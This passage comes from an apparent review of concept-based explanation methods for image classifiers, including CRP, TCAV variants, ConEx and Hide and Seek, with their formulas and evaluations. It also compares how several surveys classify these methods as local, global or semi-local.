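Those zeros already look different, so clustering the pictures themselves might have separated them too. Lapuschkin and colleagues' tests on video games are more informative. For recordings of *Breakout* and *Video Pinball*, clustering the heatmaps revealed phases of play that were harder to see from clustering the game frames. They also plotted each heatmap as a point on a two-dimensional map, which made the groups easier to inspect. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019) later drew such maps from an intermediate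 result of the clustering rather than the preprocessed data.

SpRAy can reveal a strategy that a model uses for only a fifth of the images in a class, which an average could easily hide. But it doesn't identify what the strategy is or measure its effect on the output. It also compares heatmaps by location, so a cue that appears in a different place in every photograph may not form a group. Clark and colleagues found that heatmaps highlight watermarks even in networks that never learned to rely on them. A group of heatmaps centred on a tag therefore doesn't prove that the model relies on the tag, but it is a reason to remove the tag and run the model again.

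### Concept Relevance Propagation and "glocal" explanations

Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) splits one heatmap into several, one for each concept. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, treat each channel of a convolutional layer as a concept. They run LRP backwards from the class score to that layer, keep the relevance of one channel, set the rest to zero, and continue down to the pixels. For a neuron j in the chosen layer, the LRP rule becomes

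Rᵢ←ⱼ = (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ) · δⱼ · Rⱼ,

where Rᵢ←ⱼ is the relevance that j hands to neuron i below it, and δⱼ is 1 if j belongs to the chosen channel and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a pixel receives a relevance of 2 through a "stripes" channel and −2 through a "grass" channel. The ordinary heatmap shows 0 at that pixel, while CRP shows 2 on one map and −2 on the other. The values on each map sum to that channel's total contribution to the prediction. In a photograph of a woodpecker called a northern flicker, the ordinary heatmap was brightest at the head. CRP showed that the most relevant single feature was the dotted texture, which the network found mainly on the body.

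The maps don't show what a channel stands for, so Achtibat and colleagues search a dataset for the pictures in which the channel was most relevant to a class, and show the relevant parts of those pictures. Researchers usually pick the pictures that activate the channel most, but a channel can be highly active without affecting the prediction. Achtibat and colleagues found several channels that responded to buttons. For a picture of a remote control, the channels for round buttons counted in favour of "remote control", while one for keyboard keys counted against it.

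Achtibat and colleagues call such explanations "glocal", a blend of "global" and "local". The relevance of a channel is local because it applies to one prediction, while the example pictures are global in the sense that they show what the channel generally responds to. A glocal explanation therefore need not describe how the model treats a whole class.

A local explanation can still lead to a wider finding. In a photograph of a safe, the heatmap highlighted a band with a watermark, and Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) identified the channels responsible. Switching off the 20 most relevant channels showed that they helped the prediction but weren't decisive. Achtibat and colleagues then searched for other classes that relied on one of these channels. The network used it to detect similar watermarks on whistles, mops, screws and can openers, but also to detect a puma's whiskers and spiders'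 webs. Deleting the channel would therefore have removed some legitimate evidence as well as a shortcut.

They also tested whether CRP helps people notice a shortcut. They trained one classifier to rely on a black border around the picture and another that didn't, and asked 25 people per explanation method whether the border had affected a prediction:

| Explanation | Noticed that the border mattered | Noticed that it didn't |
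|---|---|---|
| CRP | 89% | 73% |
| Grad-CAM | 75% | 53% |
| Integrated Gradients | 54% | 50% |

Guessing would give 50%. Participants who saw Integrated Gradients were nevertheless the most confident, and those who saw CRP rated its explanations the least clear. Participants knew which artefact to look for, so the study doesn't show that CRP would help them discover an unexpected one.

CRP's main weakness is its assumption that one channel represents one concept. Fong and Vedaldi found that concepts and units often don't match one to one. A CRP map labelled "fur" may therefore show only part of the network's evidence for fur, mixed with evidence for something else. CRP also inherits LRP's rules for dividing relevance.

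### TCAV with Integrated Gradients

TCAV's sensitivities are already local, but they measure only a slope. The zebra score might rise steeply in the "striped" direction for a photograph with no stripes in it. Schrouff and colleagues' Integrated Conceptual Sensitivity (ICS) also takes account of how far the photograph has moved in that direction from a baseline:

ICS = [(a − a′) · v] × ∫₀¹ ∇h(a′ + t(a − a′)) · v dt.

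Here a and a′ are the activations for the photograph and the baseline, v is the CAV, and h is the model's output for the class. The first factor is the distance moved in the direction of the concept, and the second is the average slope along the way.

Suppose the activations are (2, 1), the baseline is (0, 0), the CAV for "striped" is (0.6, 0.8), and the output equals the first activation. Along the CAV, the distance from the baseline is 2·0.6 + 1·0.8 = 2 and the slope of the output is 0.6, so ICS attributes 2·0.6 = 1.2 of the output of 2 to "striped". It would attribute 2·1 = 2 to a second concept with the direction (1, 0). The two contributions add up to 3.2, more than the whole output, because the directions overlap. ICS therefore lacks attribution completeness, the main advantage of Integrated Gradients.

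For a global explanation, Schrouff and colleagues average the ICS values, whereas TCAV counts the positive sensitivities. They compared the two methods on the coloured bars that Goyal and colleagues had used. Colour and orientation were unrelated in this version, and the network identified the orientation of every test bar correctly. TCAV still found colour significant in two of three layers. Goyal and colleagues had found no such error with balanced colours, so balancing the data evidently doesn't always prevent it.

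ICS gave colour a score near zero. Orientation scored about 50% for vertical bars and −50% for horizontal ones, which is correct for a network that outputs the probability of "vertical". But the orientation score would average about zero over equal numbers of both, as in the x₁·x₂ example, so the average is informative only within a class.

Keeping the magnitudes also makes it possible to rank concepts. For "basketball", TCAV gave the maximum score of 1 to the ball, the hoop, the floor and the players' jerseys. ICS ranked the ball first, then the hoop, with the floor and jerseys last. Ghorbani and colleagues had found jerseys more important than the ball, but they used a different network and method, so the results don't directly conflict.

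ICS needs a reliable CAV, which is hard to obtain when a layer has many more activations than there are example pictures. It also needs a baseline, which one can get by subtracting some of the concept from the photograph's own activations, a′ = a − λv. The formula then reduces to h(a) − h(a′), the fall in the output when that amount of the concept is removed.

Schrouff and colleagues asked 78 machine learning researchers and practitioners to predict whether a network would label each of 40 pictures "zebra". Participants were right 69% of the time with no explanation, 65% with global explanations and 82% with both global and local ones. No group saw only local explanations, so it isn't clear whether the combination helped or local explanations alone would have done as well. The task also favours local explanations, because it involves predicting individual outputs. Some participants wondered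 whether the list of concepts was complete, and whether scores of zero for every concept meant that the network would answer "not zebra".

### ConEx

*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) automates the choice of concepts and shows where each one appears. It uses the language model GPT-4o to list visible attributes of each class, such as "yellow beak" for a hornbill, and a segmentation model to find them in photographs. It discards attributes that appear in fewer than 15% of the class's photographs or fail a test of how well they cover the object.

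ConEx computes a concept's vector by averaging the activations of 100 image regions that show the concept and subtracting the average for 100 regions that show other concepts. Averaging this vector over positions leaves one weight per channel. The weighted sum of a new image's activation channels gives a map of where the network detects the concept, much as in De Santis and colleagues' Visual-TCAV. ConEx multiplies this map by a map of LRP relevance, so a region is bright only if the network detects the concept there and the region also matters for the class.

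To combine the concepts into one saliency map, ConEx blanks out the region of each concept k and weights its map by the relative fall in the class probability p:

wₖ = (p − p without k) / p.

If blanking out the beak lowers the probability of "hornbill" from 0.9 to 0.6, the weight is 0.3/0.9, or about 0.33. To get a concept's global score, ConEx adds up the values on the concept's map for each photograph and averages these totals over the class. This average does not use the weights wₖ, so a concept can have a high global score even if blanking it out hardly changes any prediction.

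Elisha and colleagues tested the saliency maps by revealing or deleting pixels in order of importance and tracking the model's output. On a standard image collection with a widely used network, ConEx scored 59.1 for insertion, where higher is better, against 58.0 for the best competing method and 54.8 for Grad-CAM. For deletion, where lower is better, the corresponding scores were 8.5, 9.5 and 12.7. The lead over the best competitor is small, and the deletion test resembles the blanking used to set ConEx's weights. ConEx also did best on most measures in a test with artificial birds, in which researchers can remove whole body parts instead of pixels.

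ConEx produces heatmaps labelled with named concepts without anyone having to collect example pictures, but the vocabulary comes from outside the model being explained. Elisha and colleagues suggest that meaningful concepts may reduce the influence of spurious correlations on explanations. But if the model relies on a spurious correlation, the explanation should show it. GPT-4o is unlikely to list "source tag" as an attribute of horses, and the coverage test favours attributes of the object over anything in the background. ConEx might then attribute a classifier's prediction to manes and hooves when the classifier relied on the tag.

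ConEx produces local maps only for convolutional networks. For vision transformers, it produces only class-level scores. Transformers mix information from all parts of an image, so the activations at a position no longer correspond reliably to that part of the image.

### Hide and Seek

*Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) requires only the model's inputs and outputs. To test the concept "smiling", the method uses a separate model, trained on pictures and text, to find the 50 photographs that best match the word. The same model compares small patches of each photograph with the word, and the method hides the patches whose similarity is more than 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, typically about 7% of the picture. It chooses from seven ways to hide a patch, including blurring it and painting it black, and picks the one that best removes the concept according to the picture-and-text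 model.

The local attribution is the model's output for the original photograph minus its output for the masked one. If hiding the smile lowers the probability of "male" from 0.9 to 0.7, the local attribution of "smiling" is 0.2. The global attribution is the average local attribution over the 50 photographs, divided by the standard deviation.

Dividing by the standard deviation is meant to penalise noisy concepts, but it also favours consistent effects over large ones. Suppose hiding one concept lowers the output by 0.02 in half of the photographs and by 0.04 in the rest. The mean is 0.03 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so the score is 3. If hiding another concept lowers the output by 0.6 in half of the photographs and not at all in the rest, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.3, so the score is 1. The second concept ranks lower even though its average effect is ten times as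 large.

The methods also differ in which inputs their "global" explanations cover. TCAV and ConEx summarise over photographs of a class, whereas Hide and Seek summarises over photographs that clearly show the concept. A concept that is rare in the class but matters a great deal whenever it is present could rank high in Hide and Seek and low in an average over the class.

Tokas and colleagues compared Hide and Seek's global scores with a ground truth for celebrity faces and everyday scenes. With one network, the rank correlation was 0.62 for faces and 0.32 for scenes, compared with 0.32 and 0.03 for TCAV. The ground truth favours Hide and Seek because both rely on masking concepts. They therefore ran a second test, in which they added a coloured block for each class to a growing share of the training pictures. As the classifiers came to rely on the block, the scores for real concepts should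 shrink. Hide and Seek's scores did shrink, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82, while TCAV's showed no significant relationship. This is better evidence, but it concerns the overall size of the scores, not whether the right concept ranks first.

The method doesn't use the model's internals, so it also works on systems that don't classify pictures. Tokas and colleagues applied it to ten captioning models and found that a tie in the picture made nine of them more likely to use male words, while a cake made seven of them more likely to use female words.

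Masking can't test concepts that have no location, such as lighting, or separate concepts in the same place, since hiding a mouth removes both lipstick and a smile. It can also miss redundant evidence. If a model labels a picture "ship" whenever it detects a boat or a harbour, hiding only one of them in a picture that contains both doesn't change the label, so both concepts get a score of zero.

### Counting explanations over a behaviour

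*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) deals with redundancy by testing sets of concepts. An abductive explanation is a set that preserves the prediction when every other concept is erased. A contrastive explanation is a set whose erasure changes the prediction. Both kinds of set must be minimal, meaning that no smaller subset has the same effect. The ship example has two abductive explanations, {boat} and {harbour}, and one contrastive explanation, {boat, harbour}.

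They obtain a direction for each concept from CLIP's text encoder and learn a linear map between CLIP's activations and those of the model under study. One of their procedures erases a concept by removing the component of the activations along its direction while preserving the strength of the other concepts.

The vocabularies have 150 to 300 concepts, so checking every combination is impossible. Canizales and colleagues assume that restoring an erased concept never moves the prediction away from the original prediction. They can then test whether a set of concepts is sufficient in a single run by erasing all the others. A concept that counts against the class could violate this assumption, although their checks on the models generally supported it.

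To combine the local explanations into a global one, the analyst chooses a behaviour, such as "trucks that the model misclassifies", finds the explanations for each picture, and makes a histogram of how many pictures each explanation applies to. Unlike an average, the histogram keeps alternatives separate. If {boat} is enough to preserve the prediction for some ships and {harbour} for others, each gets its own count. The histogram doesn't show the size of a set's effect, because each set is recorded only as preserving the prediction or not.

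For most of the behaviours studied, ten or fewer explanations covered every picture, and sets of one or two concepts tended to cover more pictures than larger sets. The most frequent explanations were mostly the same in two separate halves of the pictures. However, an analyst can fairly easily find a few explanations that cover every picture when each picture has many to choose from. With one combination of procedures, a correctly classified car had about 548 abductive explanations on average.

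Some frequent explanations were odd, such as one for correctly classified ships that combined "boat", "wreck" and "sea" with "sausage". The classifier in that case was CLIP itself. With other networks, an odd explanation may also come from an error in the conversion to and from CLIP. Canizales and colleagues raise this possibility for the type of network that produced the most implausible explanations.

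## Evidence from reviews: how general surveys classify concept methods

Several of the methods described so far explain both single predictions and whole classes, so a survey that gives each method one label leaves something out, and different surveys leave out different things. Comparing surveys shows which labels researchers agree on and why they disagree about the rest. Agreement is only weak evidence that a label is right, because surveys draw on earlier ones. Schwalbe and Finzel, for instance, took the terms for their taxonomy from more than 70 earlier surveys.

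### Four ways to build a taxonomy

Speith picked eleven papers that seemed representative, without a systematic search, and found that their authors had built taxonomies in four ways.

Samek and Müller (2019) sort methods by how they work. A method may perturb the input, use the model's internal structure (its gradients, for example), or combine explanations from other methods, which they call "meta-explanation". McDermid and colleagues (2021) sort mostly by what a method produces, which can be importance scores for features, representative examples, or a surrogate (a simpler model that imitates the original). LIME's weighted sum is a surrogate that imitates the model near one input.

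Five of the papers classify methods along several separate dimensions, mainly the three common ones: post hoc or by design, model-agnostic or model-specific, and local or global. Some add other dimensions. *Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods through Their Output Formats* (Vilone and Longo, 2021) adds the form of the output, which can be numbers, rules, text, pictures or a mixture.

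The other four papers, including those by Angelov and colleagues (2021) and Belle and Papantonis (2021), mix these approaches. They first separate post hoc methods from models explainable by design, then model-agnostic methods from model-specific ones. Their lowest level has roughly four categories: explanation by simplification, explanation by feature relevance, visual explanation and local explanation.

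Speith is most critical of these mixed taxonomies because their four categories look like alternatives but overlap. LIME fits all four, since it simplifies the model, shows the relevance of features through its coefficients, can display those coefficients as a picture, and explains one prediction. Speith also sees no basis for reserving "visual" and "local" for model-agnostic methods, as Angelov et al. and Belle and Papantonis do. The gradient saliency map, probably the best-known explanation that is both visual and local, would then count as neither because it is model-specific.

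### Why the labels conflict

Speith also compared the labels that five of the papers give to well-known methods. A dash means that the paper doesn't classify the method.

| | Angelov and colleagues | Belle and Papantonis | McDermid and colleagues | Samek and Müller | Vilone and Longo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **TCAV** | Concept models | – | – | Meta-explanation | Numerical |
| **LIME** | Surrogate model | Simplification | Feature importance (perturbation) | Surrogates | Mixed |
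| **Integrated Gradients** | – | Feature relevance | Feature importance (gradient) | Local perturbations | Visual |
| **DeepLIFT** | – | Feature relevance | Feature importance (perturbation) | Leveraging structure | Visual |
| **Counterfactuals** | – | Local explanation | Example-based | – | – |

Each paper labels TCAV differently, but all three labels are correct because they refer to different things, namely the units of the explanation, the way the method works, and the form of its output. In the earlier example with five zebra photographs, the explanation was about "striped", which makes it a concept explanation. The TCAV score came from counting the positive sensitivities, each of which explains one photograph, so it is reasonable to call the method a meta-explanation. The score was 0.6, so the output is numerical.

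Angelov and colleagues have separate categories for "global methods" and "concept models", and TCAV could go in either. A reader who finds it only under "concept models" might wrongly conclude that it isn't global, even though that label describes the vocabulary of its explanations rather than their scope.

Part of the conflict over LIME is only wording, because "simplification" and "surrogates" are two names for the same category. The rest arises because LIME produces both a surrogate model and importance scores, which are the surrogate's coefficients.

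The disagreement over Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT is more serious. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its activation for a reference input and passes the differences back through the network. McDermid and colleagues and Samek and Müller both classify the two methods by how they work, but McDermid and colleagues say that only DeepLIFT relies on perturbation, while Samek and Müller say that only Integrated Gradients does. Speith reports this reversal without explaining it. A likely reason is that both methods combine changes to the input with information from inside the network. Integrated Gradients computes gradients at many altered versions of the input, and DeepLIFT uses the network's structure to compare the input with the reference. If a taxonomy allows only one label, either choice is defensible.

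A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output, such as "with 5,000 more in income, the loan would have been approved". It is local because it concerns one applicant, and example-based because the altered applicant is an example. Belle and Papantonis classify counterfactuals inconsistently, listing them as local explanations in their overview but describing them in the section on simplification.

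Speith proposes a combined taxonomy that would remove most of these conflicts. It keeps the three common dimensions and adds separate ones for how a method works, what it produces and what form the output takes. A method can have several values in one dimension. Speith classifies both TCAV and counterfactuals as producing "feature relevance", but TCAV as global and counterfactuals as local.

Speith notices that counterfactuals and TCAV differ in more than scope. Counterfactuals refer to features that the model already receives, such as income, while TCAV refers to features that the user has constructed, such as "striped". Speith suggests subdividing "feature relevance" by the type of feature, which would separate scope from vocabulary. The suggestion came from the difficulty of classifying these two methods rather than from a theory of concepts. It may be hard to apply consistently, because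 some of the eleven papers already have such subcategories, and these differ between papers even more than the main categories do.

### TCAV in the survey of surveys

Schwalbe and Finzel searched more systematically, combining search terms in Google Scholar, scanning the titles of the first 300 results for each search, and following references to further reviews. Their search covered papers from 2010 to early 2021. They chose more than 50 methods to illustrate their taxonomy. They wanted diverse and recent examples, so the number of methods of each kind doesn't show how common that kind is.

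Their taxonomy follows the steps of building an explanation system. A developer first defines the task and the model, then chooses the properties of the explanation method, then decides how to evaluate it. The taxonomy places scope in the second step, among the method's inputs, because an explanation of a model's general behaviour needs inputs that represent that behaviour.

Schwalbe and Finzel call heatmap methods "typical examples for local-only explanators". Their examples of global methods include SpRAy, rule extraction, and feature visualisation, which finds or generates images that strongly activate part of a network. TCAV is not among these examples; they discuss it with Network Dissection, Net2Vec and ACE under "inner representation", which concerns how a model represents the world. They also list it under the output type "prototype", because a CAV describes the typical activation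 pattern for a concept.

A table at the end of the survey classifies each method by its main properties. It lists TCAV as post hoc, model-specific and global. TCAV's object is the model's representation, its form is visual, and its output type is "feature importance" instead of "prototype". The two output types are easy to reconcile, since TCAV produces both a CAV, a kind of prototype, and a score, a measure of importance. "Visual" is harder to defend, because neither a direction in activation space nor a score is a picture. Vilone and Longo's label, "numerical", seems better.

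The label "global" is also doubtful by the survey's own definitions. Schwalbe and Finzel call an explanation global if it is valid in the complete input space, and local if it is valid near one input or a group of given inputs. A TCAV score for zebras covers only a group of zebra photographs, so on a strict reading it is local. Schwalbe and Finzel themselves describe TCAV's derivatives as measuring a concept's "local attribution". Only the CAV applies to every input, so "global" fits TCAV's representation of "striped" better than its explanation of zebra predictions.

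A single entry in this table is weak evidence anyway, because the ticks for two methods appear to have been swapped. A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average output over a dataset changes with one feature. An individual conditional expectation plot (unrelated to the concept method ICE) does the same for individual cases. The survey's text describes the first as global and the second as its local equivalent, but in the table only the second has a tick for "global".

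Other entries show that Schwalbe and Finzel don't treat all concept explanations as global. Concept-wise Grad-CAM, which draws a separate heatmap for each of several concepts that help explain a prediction, has no tick for "global". Neither do semantic bottlenecks, which are closely related to concept bottleneck models. Most of the concept methods with a plain tick, such as TCAV, ACE and *Network Dissection*, search a trained network for directions or units. *Net2Vec* has a tick in brackets.

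The survey also contains an idea that could make the choice between "local" and "global" less important. Among the measures of explanation quality, Schwalbe and Finzel list "completeness" or coverage, which is the part of the input space where an explanation is faithful. (This is different from both attribution completeness and model completeness.) Coverage expresses scope as a number, and reporting that number with the group it was measured on is more informative than either label. For example, the claim "moving slightly towards 'striped' raises the zebra score" held for three of the five zebra photographs, so its coverage of that group was 60%, which is the same as the TCAV score.

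### Where surveys agree about scope

Vilone and Longo also assign a scope to each method. They searched Google Scholar with three phrases, including "interpretable machine learning", and found around 170 peer-reviewed publications. They then followed reference lists until they found nothing new. They excluded studies that only applied an existing method to a particular problem.

Vilone and Longo classify concept activation vectors as global, as Schwalbe and Finzel do. They also classify SHAP as global, whereas Schwalbe and Finzel classify it as local only. SHAP scores explain a single prediction, but researchers often average them over a dataset, so the classification depends on whether one means the individual scores or the averages. Vilone and Longo don't apply either reading consistently. They classify TreeExplainer, a version of SHAP for models made of decision trees, as local, although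 the title of the paper they cite for it begins "From local explanations to global understanding".

A more recent survey introduces a scope between the two. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, call an explanation "semi-local" if it concerns a group of samples that belong to one category or share a concept. They reserve "global" for explanations of the entire model or of its neurons. With their labels added, the comparison looks like this:

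| | Vilone and Longo | Schwalbe and Finzel | Wan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Integrated Gradients, LRP, Grad-CAM** | Local | Local | Local |
| **TCAV, ACE** | Global | Global | Semi-local |
| **SpRAy** | Global | Global | Local |

All three surveys agree on how to classify methods that only produce a heatmap for one image. They differ on methods that first compute something for each image and then summarise the results. For TCAV and ACE, the difference is mostly in wording, because "semi-local" is a more exact name for an explanation of a class. The disagreement about SpRAy is substantive. Wan and colleagues seem to have classified it by its input, which is heatmaps for individual images, and the other two surveys by its output, which is a set of strategies that the model uses across many images.

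### Two vision surveys from 2025

Wan and colleagues sort methods along four dimensions. "Intent" separates post hoc methods from models explainable by design, and "object" is their term for scope. "Presentation" is the form of the explanation, such as a number, a heatmap, a tree or a set of concepts. "Methodology" follows computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation", which ranks association below intervention and counterfactual reasoning. Under this scheme, TCAV is a post hoc, semi-local method that outputs a number and uses attribution, a kind of association. Classifying TCAV as association is consistent with Goyal and colleagues' finding that a correlation between concepts can show up in TCAV results as an effect on the model.

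A method can have several labels in the same dimension. Wan and colleagues also warn that the four dimensions aren't independent. For example, someone who wants a heatmap for one image from an already trained model is, in effect, limited to attribution or perturbation. This helps practitioners, because a few practical requirements are enough to narrow the choice of method.

It is less helpful for understanding concept methods, because "semi-local" mixes scope with vocabulary. One subgroup, "category", is a range of inputs, while another, "semantic concept", is a unit of explanation. Concept bottleneck models are tagged as semi-local under both subgroups but not as local, even though the concept values they produce explain single predictions. Their use of concepts seems to have been enough to exclude them from the local group.

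The presentation dimension also has a subgroup for methods that present their explanations as concepts. It includes concept bottleneck models but not TCAV, the best-known method for testing concepts in a trained network, because TCAV's output is a number.

*xAI-CV* (Nguyen, Pham and Vo, 2025) uses a simpler scheme with four families. Saliency maps show which parts of an image influence a model's prediction, and concept bottleneck models show which concepts the model uses to make it. Prototype methods compare parts of an image with typical examples learned in training. For example, a model might label a bird a sparrow because its head resembles a particular sparrow's head. The fourth family, "hybrid approaches", combines the others.

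Nguyen and colleagues put TCAV in the hybrid family, on the grounds that it combines concepts with gradients. This is a strange choice, because TCAV doesn't use a saliency map, a bottleneck or a prototype, and using gradients isn't enough to make a method a hybrid, since Grad-CAM uses them and counts as a saliency method. The more likely reason is that they define their concept family by one architecture, the concept bottleneck, which leaves no other family for a method that tests concepts without changing the model. TCAV isn't excluded for being post hoc, since the concept family includes a post hoc version of the bottleneck, which adds a concept layer to the features of a trained network.

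The survey also uses "global" in another sense. Nguyen and colleagues say that one weakness of the original concept bottleneck models is that their concepts are "only global", meaning that a concept value applies to the whole image and doesn't show where the concept is. A reader who took the word in its usual sense might wrongly conclude that these models can't explain single predictions.

The survey gives the correct formula for the TCAV score but interprets a score of 0.9 as showing that the concept is highly important for the class. This is misleading because the score does not measure the size of each effect.

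So the newer surveys don't settle where TCAV belongs. Post hoc is the only label that all the surveys, old and new, give it when they address the question. This is probably because every step of TCAV takes place after training, whereas its scope changes between the sensitivities and the final score.

### Recording the steps of an explanation

In GFGE, the framework from October 2026, Zhong has the analyst break a method into operations and assign each operation one of five roles, rather than give the method a label. The roles are interpreting the data, reading the model's own mechanism, recording the model's outputs, doing any additional post hoc analysis, and selecting and presenting the findings for a particular audience. Every claim in the final explanation has a record of its source, the operation that produced it, the earlier claims it depends on, and its scope, assumptions and limitations.

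For TCAV, Zhong specifies only that someone has to connect the learned features to meaningful concepts, and that estimating a concept's influence on the model is a post hoc step. Applied to the five zebra photographs, two of the records might look like this:

| | Third photograph | All five photographs |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim** | A small move towards "striped" lowers the zebra score | The same move raises the score in three of the five |
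| **Operation** | Taking the derivative along the CAV | Counting the positive derivatives |
| **Depends on** | The CAV | The five sensitivities, and through them the CAV |
| **Scope** | One photograph | Five zebra photographs |
| **Assumption** | The CAV represents stripes | The five are typical of zebra photographs |
| **Limitation** | Holds only for very small changes | Ignores the size of each effect |

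Scope is now a property of each claim, so TCAV as a whole doesn't need to be classified as local or global. Zhong makes the same point about attribution. LIME is typically local, but combining local attributions across a dataset can support a global analysis, and the scope depends on the question and the evidence the analyst examined. The records also show that both claims fail if the CAV represents something other than stripes.

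The framework can handle cases that don't fit the distinction between post hoc methods and models explainable by design. CBM-zero, for example, takes a trained model and builds an invertible mapping from its activations to concepts, producing a converted model that predicts from concepts. Building the mapping is a post hoc analysis of the original model, while reading how the concepts lead to an output is direct inspection of the converted one. Zhong records these as two operations and requires the analyst to state which model each concerns. Similarly, the same if-then rule can be post hoc evidence if it comes from a surrogate that imitates the model, or part of the mechanism if the model itself predicts with it.

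The evidence that GFGE works in practice is thin. Zhong chose the literature for its relevance to the argument and says this selection can't be used to estimate how common anything is. The main test compares GFGE with Schwalbe and Finzel's taxonomy and with a guide that matches methods to the needs of different users. It covers three methods, which Zhong selected for their variety and coded alone. Nobody has checked whether a second person would assign the same roles, and Zhong did not run a user study. A taxonomy with dozens of examples can at least be compared with other taxonomies, as Speith did. Zhong proposes a proper test, in which at least two people would code unfamiliar methods under fixed rules and report how often they agreed.

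A complete record can also describe a bad explanation. Zhong states that fitting a method into the framework doesn't show that the method's claims are correct, faithful to the model or useful.

### One taxonomy, several, or a database

One of Schwalbe and Finzel's aims is a single taxonomy that would let researchers compare methods in the same terms and notice untried combinations. But a taxonomy detailed enough to describe every method is hard to use, and their difficulties with TCAV and the dependence plots suggest that it is also hard to apply consistently. Speith makes the related complaint that Sokol and Flach's checklist no longer gives an overview because it has more than 30 dimensions.

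The argument for keeping several taxonomies is that readers want different things. Speith recommends sorting by how methods work for people developing new methods, and sorting by result for people choosing one for an application. Taxonomies with separate dimensions suit readers who want to understand the whole field. Speith recommends the mixed kind for newcomers because the papers that use it cover so many methods. This is odd advice after the criticism of mixed taxonomies, since newcomers are the least likely to notice that the categories overlap. Specialists may need their own taxonomies, and some already exist for pathology and medicine.

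Speith also suggests a decision tree that would lead a user through a series of questions to a suitable method. The idea comes from Arya and colleagues, but in their tree each question appears only once, while Speith would allow questions and methods to appear on several branches. This repetition is necessary for concept methods. If an early question is whether the user wants to understand one prediction or a whole class, then ICE and CRAFT belong on both branches, and so does TCAV if the user keeps the individual sensitivities. There could also be separate trees for different fields. A tree for decisions that put lives at risk might exclude some post hoc methods, in line with Cynthia Rudin's argument for models that are interpretable from the start.

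The third proposal is a database that users can search and sort by any property. This suits concept methods best, because a database doesn't need to put one distinction above another. Scope and vocabulary can be separate fields, and a search for "concepts" and "one prediction" would return concept bottleneck models, Concept Relevance Propagation and Visual-TCAV's local explanations. The database would work better with an entry for each kind of explanation than with one for each method. TCAV would have one entry for its sensitivities and another for its class score, much as Zhong keeps a record for each claim.

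Somebody would still have to fill in the entries. McDermid and colleagues disagreed with Samek and Müller about Integrated Gradients, though both groups knew the literature well, so the fields would need written rules. The double coding that Zhong proposes for GFGE would also be a sensible check.

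## Evidence from reviews: how specialised surveys divide concept methods

General surveys have to fit TCAV into schemes designed mainly for heatmaps and surrogate models, while surveys that cover only concept methods can assume the vocabulary and classify methods by other criteria. The main specialised survey is *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, which Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues published in *ACM Computing Surveys* in 2025. Its tables label almost every method as local, global or both, so readers can count how often specialists consider concept explanations global.

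### Kinds of concept and kinds of explanation

Poeta and colleagues searched five digital libraries for terms such as "concept-based" or "prototype" combined with "explainable AI" or "interpretability". They accepted peer-reviewed papers published from 2017 to July 2023 in top-ranked conferences or journals, along with influential works those papers cited. They screened titles and abstracts, read the remaining papers in full and chose the final list by consensus.

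Poeta and colleagues found that researchers use "concept" for four things. A symbolic concept is one that people define, such as "beak", and it usually needs labelled examples. An unsupervised concept basis is a cluster of inputs that the network treats as similar, such as green birds. A prototype is a training example or part of one, such as the hooked beak in a particular photograph of a parrot. A textual concept is a phrase from a description of the class, usually written by a language model. Prototypes are the least obvious as concepts, since a piece of a photograph still consists of pixels. Poeta and colleagues include them because they are higher-level than single input features.

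The survey also distinguishes three types of explanation. A class-concept relation gives a concept's importance for a class, or a rule such as "beak implies parrot". A node-concept association assigns a concept to a unit inside the network. A concept visualisation highlights the input features that best represent a concept. For symbolic concepts, this looks much like an ordinary saliency map, but it shows which pixels represent "beak" rather than which ones raised the "parrot" score. Concept methods therefore often produce feature attributions as well.

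Poeta and colleagues say they compare methods on 13 dimensions but list 14. Seven of these, including scope, describe the concepts and explanations. Three describe the data, task and network, and four cover resources and evaluation, such as whether the code is public.

A user answers at most three questions to choose among the survey's nine categories of method. The first two are whether the user can modify the model and whether they have labelled concepts. A third, if needed, depends on the earlier answers. For example, someone with a fixed model and labelled concepts has to decide whether to link the concepts to classes or to units. Someone who can build a new model and has labelled concepts has to say whether the labels belong to the same dataset as the task. The questions don't cover whether the user wants to explain one prediction or the whole model.

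### Counting the scope labels

The survey's tables contain 42 entries, which fall into the nine categories as follows:

| Category | Example | Global only | Local and global | Local only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Post hoc, labelled concepts linked to classes** | TCAV | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **Post hoc, labelled concepts linked to units** | Network Dissection | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| **Post hoc, discovered concepts** | ACE | 4 | 2 | 0 |
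| **By design, concepts learned with the task** | Concept bottleneck model | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| **By design, concepts added after training** | Post hoc concept bottleneck model | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| **By design, discovered clusters** | Self-explaining neural network | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **By design, prototypes** | ProtoPNet | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| **By design, labelled and discovered concepts** | CBM-AUC | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **By design, generated concepts** | LaBO | 1 | 1 | 0 |
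| **Total** | | **28** | **8** | **5** |

Of the 16 post hoc entries, 11 are global only, three are local and global, and one is local only. The remaining entry, which covers two techniques for recovering the concepts that generated a dataset, has no scope label or explanation type. Of the 26 by-design entries, 17 are global only, five are local and global, and four are local only. In total, 13 of the 42 entries have a local label, so even by this count a concept explanation does not have to be global.

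The true share is probably higher, because several of the "global only" labels don't match what the methods produce. The clearest case is CRAFT, which the table marks as global only, with no concept visualisation, although the survey's own text mentions CRAFT's saliency maps. Such maps explained why a network labelled a photograph of an astronaut "shovel". ICE, which also maps its concepts back onto single images, is labelled both local and global.

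Concept bottleneck models also have the label "global only". Poeta and colleagues point out that these models provide class-concept relations only if a single layer connects the concepts to the output. Koh and colleagues' X-ray model connects them with three layers, but it still lists concept values for each X-ray, which is a local explanation. The survey describes by-design models in general as having a layer that scores the presence of concepts in a given input, so most of the 17 models labelled global could also be labelled local.

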